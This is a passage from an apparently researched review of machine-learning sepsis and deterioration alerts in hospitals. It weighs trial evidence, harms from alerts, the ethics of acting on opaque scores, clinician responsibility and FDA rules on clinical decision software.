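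The adjustment is necessary because the two groups differed. All the wards began without visible alerts and ended with them, so patients in the alert group were admitted later in the pandemic on average. They were also sicker. On admission, 11.8% had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the other group, and more had weakened immune systems. In effect, the model estimates that about 3.7% of the alert group would have died without the alerts. The alerts prevented about five deaths per 1,000 admissions if that estimate is right, but almost none if it is half a percentage point too high.

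Some evidence makes a real effect plausible. Among patients who set off an alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff could see it, compared with 6.8% when they couldn't. Lactate tests were also more common when staff could see the alert. Some doctors and nurses on control wards also saw alerts, mostly because patients had moved, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

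### CONCERN and the nurses' worry

The most striking randomised result comes from a trial of CONCERN, a model that detects signs of worry in how nurses document their patients. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which randomised 74 units at four hospitals in the northeastern United States. Staff on half of the units saw the model's green, yellow or red score. The rules for calling for help stayed the same on all units. The trial was later published in *Nature Medicine*, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

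The CONCERN group had 181 deaths in 33,024 hospital stays, and the control group had 265 in 27,869. After adjustment, the risk of death at any given moment was 35.6% lower with CONCERN (confidence interval 22% to 47%). Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more likely, and sepsis was 7.5% less likely. Cardiac arrests did not differ significantly.

This is far more than the estimate for sepsis at the start of this section, though CONCERN covers all kinds of deterioration. Rossetti and colleagues suggest that staff moved patients to intensive care earlier, in time for treatment to work. The rise in transfers fits this explanation, but three features of the analysis make the size of the effect hard to judge.

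First, the preprint followed each patient only to the first recorded event, so a patient who was unexpectedly transferred to intensive care and died there a week later counted as a transfer, not a death. Since CONCERN increased transfers, more deaths may have gone uncounted in its group. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference in deaths, because the group had about 130 fewer deaths than the control group's rate would predict, but only about 60 more transfers.

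Another problem is that the researchers excluded patients who had received a do-not-resuscitate or do-not-intubate order before any of the events. If a red score led doctors to discuss such orders sooner, more of the dying patients would have been excluded from the CONCERN group than from the control group.

By chance, the control group had 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group had only 9. The adjusted figure accounts for whether a patient was in intensive care. NEJM Journal Watch estimated that CONCERN prevented one death for every 250 patients, but this may be too optimistic because it appears to be based on the unadjusted death rates (0.55% with CONCERN against 0.95% without).

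The reported reduction in length of stay is also wrong. Rossetti and colleagues give it as 11.2%, but the average stays in the same article are 172.7 and 157.9 hours, a reduction of 8.6%.

### Rollouts and before-and-after studies

The strongest non-randomised study is *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020), which followed the introduction of Kaiser Permanente's Advance Alert Monitor at 19 hospitals over three and a half years. Nurses at a remote centre reviewed the alerts and contacted rapid response teams. The study compared patients whose scores triggered an alert at hospitals with the programme to patients whose scores would have triggered one at hospitals that did not yet have it.

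Using the same score to select both groups avoids much of the problem with changing sepsis labels. Taj and colleagues report that the risk of death within 30 days of an alert was 16% lower with the programme (interval 10% to 22%), or about three deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible patients. But the order of the rollout was not randomised, and the patients also had an additional team of nurses monitoring them.

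*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) evaluated COMPOSER in 6,217 patients with sepsis at two San Diego emergency departments from January 2021 to April 2023. The study had no comparison hospitals still waiting for the software, so it used the months before COMPOSER was in use to project what mortality would have been without it, allowing for the season, the long-term trend and how ill the patients were. Mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than projected (interval 0.3 to 3.5 points), a relative reduction of 17%.

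Taj and colleagues report that patients got antibiotics faster only when the nurse answered the alert by saying that she would notify a doctor immediately. This supports a real effect of the alert, because if the whole department had become faster, the other patients should have benefited too. However, nurses may have chosen that answer for the patients who were most obviously ill. The changing label could also have affected the results, because patients had to meet the Sepsis-3 criteria, which depend on cultures and antibiotics.

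Amol Verma and colleagues reported in 2024 that deaths on the general medicine ward in Toronto fell from 2.1% to 1.6% of admissions after CHARTwatch was introduced, a relative reduction of 26% after adjustment. Deaths fell less on specialist wards that did not use the software, which makes a hospital-wide trend a less likely explanation. But the figures exclude deaths under palliative care, and CHARTwatch sends the palliative care team a daily list of high-risk patients. If the list led to more dying patients receiving palliative care, recorded deaths would fall even if the same number of people died.

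Nahass and colleagues studied a system that automatically calls the rapid response team when a patient's Epic Deterioration Index is high (summarised in Xi, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*). After it was introduced, fewer inpatients died and the team received more calls. An automatic call removes the delay while a nurse decides whether to ask for help, so the benefit may come from the extra visits as much as from the score.

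The other is a preprint, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*. It covers 14,254 hospital stays in the four months after one health system made Epic's sepsis model visible to clinicians. During that time, 1.21% of the patients died, while a statistical model trained on data from before the change predicted that 1.82% would.

That difference is about 87 deaths in four months, which is too many to attribute to sepsis alerts alone. If one inpatient in ten had sepsis and 15% of them would have died without the alerts, there would have been 214 deaths, and the alerts would have had to prevent four in ten of them. The period with alerts also ended on 26 December, while the earlier period included a whole winter. Recorded sepsis was less common once the alerts were on, so the patients may have been healthier in ways that the statistical model did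 not capture.

Pooling many such studies makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove these biases. The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. Another meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, found that machine-learned alerts seemed to reduce deaths more than rule-based ones did. But it compared results from different hospitals, which may also have differed in staff, patients and how they responded to alerts.

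### The TREWS comparison

Adams and colleagues published one of the most widely cited results, on TREWS, in 2022. Their study was prospective and took place at five hospitals, but nobody assigned patients to have alerts or not. The commentary on failed algorithms nevertheless calls it a "prospective multisite trial". The study compared 6,877 patients with sepsis, all of whom TREWS had flagged before their first antibiotics, by whether a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert was confirmed in that time, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

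Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences visible in the records, but several others could remain:

- Patients with a typical fever and low blood pressure are easier to recognise than patients who are only confused or weak. Doctors treat them sooner with or without software.
- A doctor who already suspects sepsis may confirm the alert while ordering the antibiotics she had planned to give anyway.
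- A quick answer may mean that the ward was quiet, well staffed or in the care of an attentive doctor, all of which help patients in other ways.
- Everyone in the first group lived long enough for a clinician to respond, while a patient who died an hour after an unanswered alert counted in the second.

An invented example shows how much the first of these could matter. Of 1,000 flagged patients with sepsis, 600 have typical signs and a 10% risk of death, and 400 have unclear signs and a 20% risk. Doctors confirm the alert within three hours for 80% of the typical patients and 50% of the unclear ones. The alerts don't change anyone's treatment.

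| | Typical signs | Unclear signs | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 480 | 200 | 88 | 12.9% |
| Not confirmed in time | 120 | 200 | 52 | 16.3% |

The difference is 3.3 percentage points, the same as in the TREWS study, even though the software had no effect. Adjustment would remove this difference if the record showed which patients had unclear signs, but records often leave out a doctor's impression at the bedside.

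The true benefit of a quick response could also be larger than 3.3 points if doctors respond fastest to the sickest patients, because the first group would then start with a higher risk. Taj and colleagues rated the study at serious risk of bias because of these uncertainties. Even a perfect adjustment would show only that answering an alert quickly is better than answering it slowly, and researchers would need a group of patients without TREWS to learn whether it saves lives.

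### Harm from alerts

Every false alert takes staff time, and some lead to treatment. Hurrying doctors was known to be dangerous before the current models. Tarabichi recalls that when American hospitals were judged on how fast they gave antibiotics for pneumonia, misdiagnosis and overuse of antibiotics increased.

The Saudi trial gives the best estimate of such harm. Of the patients who set off an alert, 80.8% started a new antibiotic during their ward stay when staff could see the alerts, compared with 72.2% when they couldn't. Antibiotics kill harmless gut bacteria and can let *C. difficile* multiply, which causes severe diarrhoea. Applying the adjusted ratios to all admissions gives, per 1,000 patients:

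| Outcome | Estimated change with visible alerts |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 5 fewer |
| Patients starting kidney replacement therapy | 7 more |
| Emergency calls for a collapsed patient | 2 more |
| *C. difficile* infections | 1 or 2 more |

Some of these increases may not reflect harm from the alerts. Patients who would otherwise have died may have lived long enough to need dialysis, and COVID-19 often damages the kidneys. But the pandemic can explain the extra dialysis only if the adjustment failed for that outcome, in which case it could have failed for deaths too. Resistant bacteria were slightly less common with the alerts, which is hard to explain if the only change was more antibiotic use.

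The MetroHealth trial found no rise in the use of antibiotics or fluids, or in *C. difficile* infections. This is reassuring about antibiotics, which about 70% of patients in both groups received, but shows little about *C. difficile*. At the Saudi rate of 0.5%, about three infections would be expected among the trial's 598 patients, too few to detect even a doubling.

In the 2026 preprint on Epic's sepsis model, antibiotic use was lower than expected after the launch, at 43.5% of stays instead of 47.0%. Doctors may have become more willing to withhold antibiotics from patients with low scores, which would be a benefit unless the low score was wrong. If patients were healthier after the launch, that could explain both the lower antibiotic use and the fall in deaths.

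Nurses' attention is harder to measure than drug use. A nurse who checks a false alarm leaves another patient waiting, and that patient may never have had an alert. The MetroHealth study included only flagged patients, so it couldn't detect harm to patients without alerts. The Saudi trial and CONCERN included nearly everyone on their wards, flagged or not, so they would have counted at least some deaths from this kind of neglect. COMPOSER sends each nurse an average of 1.65 alerts a month, which keeps the burden low.

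### Separating the model from the staff

Most of these programmes introduced other changes along with a score. The table shows how the group that did better, or seemed to, differed from its comparison group.

| Study | What the comparison group lacked |
|---|---|
| InSight | The new algorithm, though it had an older sepsis detector |
| Thai emergency department | The machine-learned alert, though it had a rule-based one |
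| CONCERN | The coloured score |
| MetroHealth | A visible flag and a message to the pharmacist |
| Saudi wards | Visible alerts, prompts and a set procedure for assessing the patient |
| Advance Alert Monitor | The score, remote nurses and their calls to the rapid response team |
| COMPOSER | The alert, the nurse's set response and any other change over time |
| TREWS | A quick answer to the alert |

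Only the first two trials test what machine learning adds to a simpler alert. One was very small, and in the other, machine learning saved four minutes. CONCERN isolates the effect of showing staff a score, because the hospitals didn't add a team or change their rules. But its control group had no comparable display, so a simpler measure of nurses' worry might have worked as well.

Complex models showed no clear advantage in reducing deaths. The adjusted reduction was 15% with the three qSOFA criteria used in the Saudi hospitals, 16% with the Advance Alert Monitor's regression and 17% with COMPOSER's neural network. These figures come from different patients and study designs, so they don't show which model is best. They suggest that a hospital may gain more from deciding who will respond, and how, than from replacing one score with a slightly more accurate one. A trial could test this by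 giving the same response team alerts from NEWS on some wards and from a complex model on others, then comparing deaths.

None of these trials compared a score shown with reasons against the same score shown without them. CONCERN's users could open a page listing the factors behind the colour. The MetroHealth team "fought the urge to show numbers" and displayed an all-or-nothing flag, which gave doctors neither a probability nor a reason. Patients there still received antibiotics sooner.

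## Whether a clinician may act on a score without its reasons

The MetroHealth flag led to faster treatment, but that doesn't settle whether a clinician may act on a score without its reasons. Some philosophers and doctors think a doctor also owes the patient reasons. Others think it is enough to prove that the score is reliable. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications from both camps and found no consensus and no movement towards one over time.

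### The argument from justification

The case against acting on an opaque score runs as follows:

1. A clinician must be able to justify a decision to the patient.
2. A justification has to give reasons about this patient, not only about patients in general.
3. An opaque score gives no reasons about this patient.
4. An opaque score therefore can't justify a decision about the patient.

The duty to justify looks too strong as it stands, because an unconscious patient can't follow any explanation, and a radiologist may recognise a cancer at a glance without being able to say how. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, note that doctors are responsible for their diagnoses whether or not the patient can understand how they reached them. But if a diagnosis turns out wrong, people expect the doctor to explain it. Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks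 First*, add that colleagues can question the radiologist, argue with her and hold her responsible. The clinician therefore still has a weaker duty to be able to defend the decision to the patient or someone acting for the patient, if necessary afterwards.

The philosopher Alex London made the best-known objection to the demand for individual reasons in 2019, when he argued that medicine has never met that demand. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) quotes the example of lithium, which doctors have used to stabilise mood for half a century without knowing why it works. They prescribe it because it has helped other patients with the same illness. According to *Data over dialogue* (2025), London thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor knows how.

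Hanhart and Zohar reply that a test result for a whole population doesn't show whether the software has classified this patient correctly. That is also true of ordinary medical evidence. A high lactate counts as a sign of sepsis only because of what happened to other people with a high lactate. Every reason of this kind places the patient in a group, and its value depends on how closely the group resembles her. At Tufts, about one in seven of the patients flagged by ESM v2 had sepsis, but many of those patients may have looked ill already. A doctor whose flagged patient looks well needs the figure for flagged patients who look well, which the Tufts study does not report.

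Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor is justified in believing an opaque score if it comes from a process that is right most of the time, a view they call computational reliabilism. Four kinds of evidence can show that a process is reliable: checks against known answers and real data, tests of whether the results depend on quirks of the model, a record of past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. They also doubt that explanations can justify belief in a score instead, because if a second program explains the first, someone has to show that the second program is right.

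The standard of being "right most of the time" is hard for a sepsis alert to meet. Six of seven flags at Tufts were false, so a doctor there would not be justified in believing that a flagged patient has sepsis. She could still be justified in believing that the patient's risk is about one in seven, if the hospital has checked this figure on similar patients. This weaker belief is still about the patient, and it is enough for some decisions.

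Durán and Jongsma's position on transparency is less clear. They present reliabilism as a way to do without it, but in the same article they call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. In *Response to our reviewers*, they say that several critics worried about using reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

They do accept part of the argument's conclusion. They say a reliable score can justify a belief about a patient's risk without justifying any particular treatment. But even if all the argument's premises are true, they show only that a score can't justify a decision by itself. Blackman and Veerapen object that many critics write as if doctors who use an unexplained tool use nothing else. A doctor who responds to an alert by examining the patient and finds a tender abdomen has a reason to act besides the score.

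### The patient who asks "why me?"

Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, defend the demand for reasons on the ground that patients need them. In patient-centred care, doctor and patient share information and decide together. Bjerring and Busch imagine a neural network that predicts an aggressive breast cancer more accurately than any expert and gives a patient called Mary a 92% risk. They argue that her doctor ought to rely on the best source available, but he can't tell her why her risk is so high. If the network also ranks surgery far above the treatment she would prefer, he can't explain that either. If he follows the network, he can't fully help Mary make an informed decision.

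Durán and Jongsma think that a lack of choice, rather than opacity, threatens a patient's autonomy. If the doctor can set out several treatments with their risks and side effects, the patient can choose among them according to her own values. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, argues that rigorous validation can help supply the kind of explanation that autonomy requires. These replies work better for choosing a treatment than for deciding whether to believe the 92%, since Mary can't weigh an operation sensibly if she doesn't know whether the number applies to her.

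The conflict depends on software that outperforms every doctor, and Bjerring and Busch call their example extreme. Current sepsis scores are far less accurate than that. Most of their alerts are false, and a doctor at the bedside can see things that are not in the record, so she has no general duty to defer to the scores. If a patient asks why she wants to start treatment, she can usually point to the fever or the blood results. Mary's problem would arise on the ward if a much more accurate score flagged patients before they had any symptoms.

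### The comparison with drugs

London's comparison with lithium has drawn the most replies. According to *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026), London finds that knowledge of both drugs and machine learning consists largely of associations and depends little on theory, and that the mechanism is often obscure. Medicine copes with these features by running trials. Ratti and Zuchowski conclude that the comparison should be between the two methods of testing. The success of drug trials gives researchers a programme to follow, though it doesn't prove that similar trials will work for software.

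The comparison sets a demanding standard. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes London's view as requiring evidence from well-designed clinical studies that using the system improves patients' outcomes. A high AUROC on old records would not be enough. Few of the scores now in hospitals have randomised evidence of that kind, so someone who accepts the comparison has reason to object to many of them, regardless of their opacity.

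Bjerring and Busch think black-box models differ from drugs with unknown mechanisms in what a doctor can tell the patient. She can describe who took part in a drug's trials and how large the effect was, whereas a neural network might rely on a mixture of education, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy that would mean nothing to anyone. But a hospital can report the same sort of facts about a score, including whom it was tested on and how often it was right. Blackman and Veerapen make a similar point in reply to a critic who says that a doctor would not prescribe lithium to someone unlike the patients in the trials. The doctor can also compare her patient with the software's training population, but only if the developer has described it.

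A more serious difference is that a drug stays the same after its trial.

| | Drug | Sepsis or deterioration score |
|---|---|---|
| What hospitals use | The same molecule everywhere | Often a locally trained formula with a local threshold |
| How it affects the patient | Directly, through the body | Only through what staff do about it |
| Defined use | A named condition and dose | Often every adult in a bed, with a response that each hospital chooses |
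| Change over time | The molecule does not change | Inputs shift when staff order tests or keep records differently |

Blackman and Veerapen cite an example from eye screening. A model that had surpassed specialists during development could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. A sepsis score can likewise fail when its inputs change, even though the disease is the same, for example if a hospital buys a new laboratory system or starts ordering lactate for everyone.

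A hospital that runs ESM v2 on its wards at a threshold of 25, with no pharmacist responding to alerts, can't rely on MetroHealth's emergency department trial of ESM v1, just as a doctor can't justify one drug by citing a trial of another. The hospital would have to test the formula, threshold and response together, and test them again whenever one of them changed.

Hanhart and Zohar use the comparison with drugs to work out what a clinician should know. A prescriber doesn't need to know how a chemist makes a drug, but must know what it is for, who should not take it and what harm it can do. For a score, that would mean knowing which patients it was tested on and where it tends to fail. Duke's one-page sheet for Sepsis Watch was an early attempt to provide this information.

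London also argued that preferring a simpler but less accurate model is dangerous, because a less accurate test misses people who are ill. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable models against the charge that preferring them is a "lethal prejudice". Blackman and Veerapen quote one reply, that better accuracy doesn't automatically improve health because people respond to software differently than to their own judgement. The MetroHealth trial fits this reply, since a score with poor accuracy elsewhere still led to faster treatment there.

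### When the clinician and the score disagree

Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens raised a different difficulty in 2020, which *The Deception of Certainty* develops further. If two equally good doctors disagree, they can compare their reasoning, and one of them may spot a mistake. A doctor who disagrees with an opaque algorithm can't examine its reasoning, so she doesn't know how much weight to give its output.

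Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's risk of sepsis at 10%, a well-calibrated score gives 40%, and she would start antibiotics at 20%. Some philosophers hold that equals who disagree should each move towards the other's view. If she averages the two estimates, she gets 25% and starts antibiotics. Other philosophers hold that she may keep her own estimate, in which case she doesn't start them.

Neither rule suits the ward very well, because the doctor and the software are not equals with the same evidence. The doctor may know that the patient's pulse is fast because he has just walked back from physiotherapy. To decide how far to revise her own judgment, she also needs to find out what information the software used that she hasn't considered, either from a list of its inputs or by rereading the chart.

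### Three decisions

How much a clinician needs to know depends on what she is about to do.

| | Checking the patient | Giving antibiotics to a patient who looks well | Refusing an intensive care bed because of a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a mistake | A few minutes of a nurse's time | Side effects, resistance, perhaps a missed diagnosis | Possibly the patient's life |
| Can staff undo it? | There is little to undo | They can stop the course but not take back the first dose | Only if they notice in time and still have a bed |
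| Time to learn more | The check itself provides information | Up to three hours under the guideline, if there is no shock | Sometimes hours, sometimes minutes |
| What staff need to know | How often alerts are right and who is free | The risk for flagged patients who look well | What intensive care would change for this patient, and why the score is low |

A nurse doesn't need an explanation of the score to check on a flagged patient. One correct alert in seven is reason enough to spend two minutes at the bedside, unless another patient needs her more urgently. Her findings can then supply the reasons for any treatment, which the score did not give. If she finds nothing, she can repeat the measurements in an hour.

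**Antibiotics for a patient who looks well.** A doctor should treat if the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm. Let p be the probability of sepsis, B the benefit of early treatment to a patient who has it, and H the harm to a patient who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile if:

p × B > (1 − p) × H, which means p > H / (B + H)

Suppose early antibiotics lower the risk of death by 3 percentage points in a patient with sepsis, and harm a patient without it as much as a half-point rise in that risk would. The treatment threshold is then 0.5 / 3.5, or 14%, about the share of flagged patients at Tufts who had sepsis. If the harm is as bad as a full point, the threshold rises to 25% and the doctor should withhold them. The benefit and harm figures are invented, but they show that doctors could agree completely about a score and still disagree about treatment.

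Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that predicts late-onset sepsis in premature babies. Out of caution, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. An explanation of the score would not settle which of them is right.

The doctor's main problem with a patient who looks well is that p is probably below the overall figure. If only 5% of such patients had sepsis, antibiotics would be a mistake at either threshold. She has time to take cultures, measure lactate and examine the patient again, and she will learn more from those results than from the reasons for the score. The clinicians who used TREWS took a similar view. When Henry and colleagues asked what would persuade them to act before a patient had symptoms, the clinicians mentioned trial evidence, or seeing patients develop sepsis after someone had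 dismissed the alert.

**Refusing an intensive care bed.** A low score is weak evidence that a patient is safe, especially a young one, since ESM v2 missed most of the sepsis in the youngest group at Tufts. A risk score also answers the wrong question. Suppose one bed is free, and two patients have these risks of death:

| | On the ward | In intensive care | Benefit of the bed |
|---|---|---|---|
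| Patient A | 10% | 4% | 6 points |
| Patient B | 30% | 28% | 2 points |

A hospital that ranked patients by risk would give the bed to B, though A would gain three times as much from it. If doctors had always sent patients like A to intensive care, a model trained on their records might put her risk near 4%, much as the pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low-risk. The hospital would then deny her the bed. The reasons for the score matter a great deal here, because a doctor who saw that asthma had lowered it could recognise the mistake. London would also object to using the score, but because nobody had tested it for this decision.

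Relying on a score also raises a question of fairness. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* argues that when people receive different treatment because of a machine's output, there is reason to prefer systems whose reasons they can trace. A family can dispute a doctor's statement that the patient is stable and doesn't need a ventilator, but a score of 12 gives them no reasons to dispute. Even with very little time, a doctor should therefore base this decision on reasons she can state, and a low score should at most prompt her to reassess whether the patient needs the bed.

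### Who is answerable

Some writers fear a "responsibility gap", in which a patient comes to harm and nobody deserves the blame because nobody understood the software. Durán and Jongsma reject this, pointing out that doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners even though they don't fully understand them. The parallel is imperfect, because a radiologist can see when a scan is blurred, whereas a doctor who gets an alert without reasons can inspect only the patient. Still, most authors covered by the review *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* agree that physicians remain responsible for what they do with an algorithm's advice.

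Clinicians who act on a score are not necessarily responsible for everything that goes wrong. Hanhart and Zohar argue that trust should be placed in the people and institutions that can answer for the software, namely its developer, the regulator, and the hospital that bought and monitors it. A clinician relies on the output only as far as it has been validated. On this view, the developer should answer for a formula that doesn't perform as described, and the hospital for its choice of threshold and for having enough staff to respond. The clinician should answer for whether she acted sensibly on what she could have known. If a hospital doubles the number of alerts without adding staff and a nurse reaches a septic patient too late, most of the fault lies with the hospital.

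Hanhart and Zohar point out that errors in software also tend to affect a whole group of patients in every hospital that uses it. A doctor who sees two such patients in a year can't detect the pattern, but the hospital or the developer can. If she overrules the software, she corrects one decision, but the formula stays the same unless the hospital gives her a way to report the problem and someone reads the reports.

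A bad outcome doesn't show that the clinician was at fault. If one alert in seven is right, a doctor who examines flagged patients carefully and finds nothing will usually be right to overrule the alert, but will sometimes be wrong. Grote and Berens worried that doctors would be blamed more for overruling an algorithm than for following it. A doctor who follows it can cite it in her defence, but overruling it leaves a record that she ignored a warning, so she may treat patients to protect herself. A hospital can reduce this pressure by judging her in either case on whether she examined the patient and had a sensible reason. If a nurse needs permission to override an alert, as the cancer nurse in California believed she did, whoever made the rule bears much of the responsibility.

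*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* considers several ways to resolve a conflict between a doctor's judgment and the software's output. A second doctor can review the patient, but this takes time and may add another subjective opinion. Asking the patient to decide which is right is unfair if the patient can't assess either, so the clinician still has the duty to act in the patient's interest.

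### What to tell the patient

Doctors can't ask for consent to every score, since ESM v2 produces a new one every 15 minutes. Hospitals could tell all patients on admission that software monitors their records, which is probably enough if an alert leads only to an extra visit from a nurse.

Patients have a stronger claim to be told about a score when it has changed their treatment. A doctor at Tufts could tell a patient that a program flagged him, that about one in seven people it flags has sepsis, and that she has examined him and would like to run some tests before deciding on antibiotics. She could add that nobody on the ward knows exactly how the program works. The patient would then know how strong the evidence is and what the doctor thinks of it, and could ask questions or refuse.

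Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to informed consent. *Responsible use of AI and robotics in medicine* reports that some authors infer a right to a decision made without AI, but holds that knowing why a system's use is justified matters more than knowing how it works. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* holds that patients can make an informed decision about a tool that nobody can explain, as they do about some medicines. Blackman and Veerapen compare such tools with idiopathic diagnoses, in which doctors can name a disease but not its cause. Patients accept treatment for those diseases, but they usually know that the cause is unknown. A patient who hears only that "the tests suggest sepsis" doesn't know that the suggestion came from a program, or how often the program is wrong.

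Disclosure matters most when a low score has contributed to a decision to deny a patient care, such as an intensive care bed. The patient, or the family if the patient is too ill, can ask for another doctor's opinion only if they know that a decision was made and that a score played a part in it.

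## What regulators require clinicians to be able to see

US federal law does not require software to show a doctor why a patient's sepsis score is high. But whether the doctor can check how the software produced the score helps determine whether the software counts as a medical device. Companies normally need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a medical device.

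### When decision software is not a medical device

The test comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains how it reads the act. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from monitors or laboratory instruments.
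2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It allows the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA recommends that vendors meet the fourth criterion by stating the software's purpose and inputs, describing in plain language how they developed and tested it, and showing relevant facts about the patient, including which data are missing. Vendors don't have to publish the formula. In 2022 the agency asked for a summary of the software's "logic or methods". It now asks for the "general approach" and mentions the logic only as an example of what to include.

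A black box can still easily fail this criterion. One of the FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The doctor has plenty of time, and the label describes the program's purpose and its 100,000 training cases. The FDA still considers it a device, partly because the doctor can't see which inputs it used or which mattered most. A list of contributing factors would provide some of this information, but such lists can mislead.

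### Time pressure

Listing the factors behind a sepsis alert would not exempt it from regulation as a medical device, because the FDA also considers how quickly the clinician has to act. In the 2022 version of its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the agency addressed time pressure under the third criterion for exemption. It reasoned that people in a hurry are more likely to accept an automated suggestion, so software for urgent decisions directs clinicians instead of supporting them. It also held that a risk score for a specific disease failed that criterion, whatever the time frame.

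The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January to delete leftover references to urgent decisions from the third criterion. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained that time pressure now counts under the fourth criterion. According to the final text, a clinician in an urgent case "is unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis" of a recommendation.

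The new version also drops the sentence about disease risk scores. Some software fails only the third criterion, because it gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software. This helps vendors of long-term predictions, but urgent ones fail the fourth criterion as well. The agency's examples show the difference:

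| Software | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart attacks and similar events from blood pressure, smoking and other facts | Does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Makes the same prediction for the next 24 hours | Regulates it as a device |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Does not intend to enforce the device rules |
| Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | Regulates it as a device |
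| Analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings and alerts staff to deterioration | Regulates it as a device |

Under the FDA's guidance, software is a device if it analyses patient information to detect "a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift. That is true for sepsis alerts, which count as devices under both versions of the guidance.

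Longer-range predictions are harder to classify. The examples classify a 24-hour prediction differently from a 90-day one, but they leave it unclear how the FDA would treat a 48-hour score that sends no alert and only helps a charge nurse assign patients.

### What the FDA has authorised

Four of the products discussed in earlier sections have been through the FDA's process:

| Product | FDA decision | What the clinician sees |
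|---|---|---|
| Rothman Index software | 1 May 2018 | A score |
| Sepsis ImmunoScore | 2 April 2024 | A score and one of four risk categories |
| eCART | 21 June 2024 | A score from 0 to 100, a colour and the odds of deterioration within 24 hours |
| Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device | 30 April 2026 | A flag and a list of factors that may have contributed |

ImmunoScore was the first sepsis product of its kind, so the order authorising it, FDA (2024), also set conditions for later ones. The company must test accuracy on representative patients whose data it did not use for training. It must check how the output responds to altered or missing inputs, and whether higher scores correspond to higher risk. It must also show that the intended users interpret the result correctly, monitor accuracy after the product goes on sale, and tell users the current results.

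The label must describe the inputs and outputs, explain how to interpret the result, and summarise the test results, including any patient groups for whom the software may work less well. It must also warn against using the output alone to decide whether a patient has sepsis or will develop it. The order lists overreliance as a risk, but it does not require the screen to show reasons for an individual patient's score. The order's approach is close to Durán and Jongsma's view that reliability can justify belief in an opaque score. It sets a lower standard than the one London took from drug trials, because the company doesn't have to show that patients do better.

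The two deterioration products went through an older route, in which a company shows its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to Innolitics' *PeraServer and PeraTrend*, a summary of the FDA's records, PeraHealth supported the Rothman Index software with retrospective studies of patients' records. AgileMD also ran a prospective study of eCART on 205,946 hospital stays in three health systems. Innolitics' *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite (“eCART”)* reports an AUROC of 0.828 for death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Edelson and colleagues' higher figure came from different hospitals and a different method.

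AgileMD scales the eCART score by specificity, so a score of 97 means that about 97% of the scores not followed by deterioration are lower, not that the patient has a 97% risk. The screen therefore also shows how often patients with that score deteriorated, which is more useful to a nurse. As with the sepsis products, clinicians should not base treatment decisions on the score alone.

### The Bayesian Health clearance

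Bayesian Health applied in March 2025 and waited almost 14 months for a decision. The device is intended to help clinicians detect sepsis early, or predict it within 24 hours, in adults anywhere in acute care. Clinicians must combine the flag with their own assessment and other laboratory data. The company has not validated the device in maternity units, in patients who had surgery in the past 90 minutes, or in trauma patients whom staff have not yet stabilised.

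The validation study covered 7,298 patients at four hospitals. Physicians judged the possible sepsis cases without knowing how the computer had sorted them. They also reviewed a sample of the stays that the computer had ruled out, to check that it had not discarded real cases. The FDA summary reports these results:

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Septic stays flagged within 24 hours of onset, before or after | 185 of 233 (79.4%) | 74.2% to 84.6% |
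| Non-septic stays never flagged | 6,715 of 7,499 (89.5%) | 88.8% to 90.2% |
| Flags that were correct | 221 of 1,895 (11.7%) | 10.0% to 13.2% |

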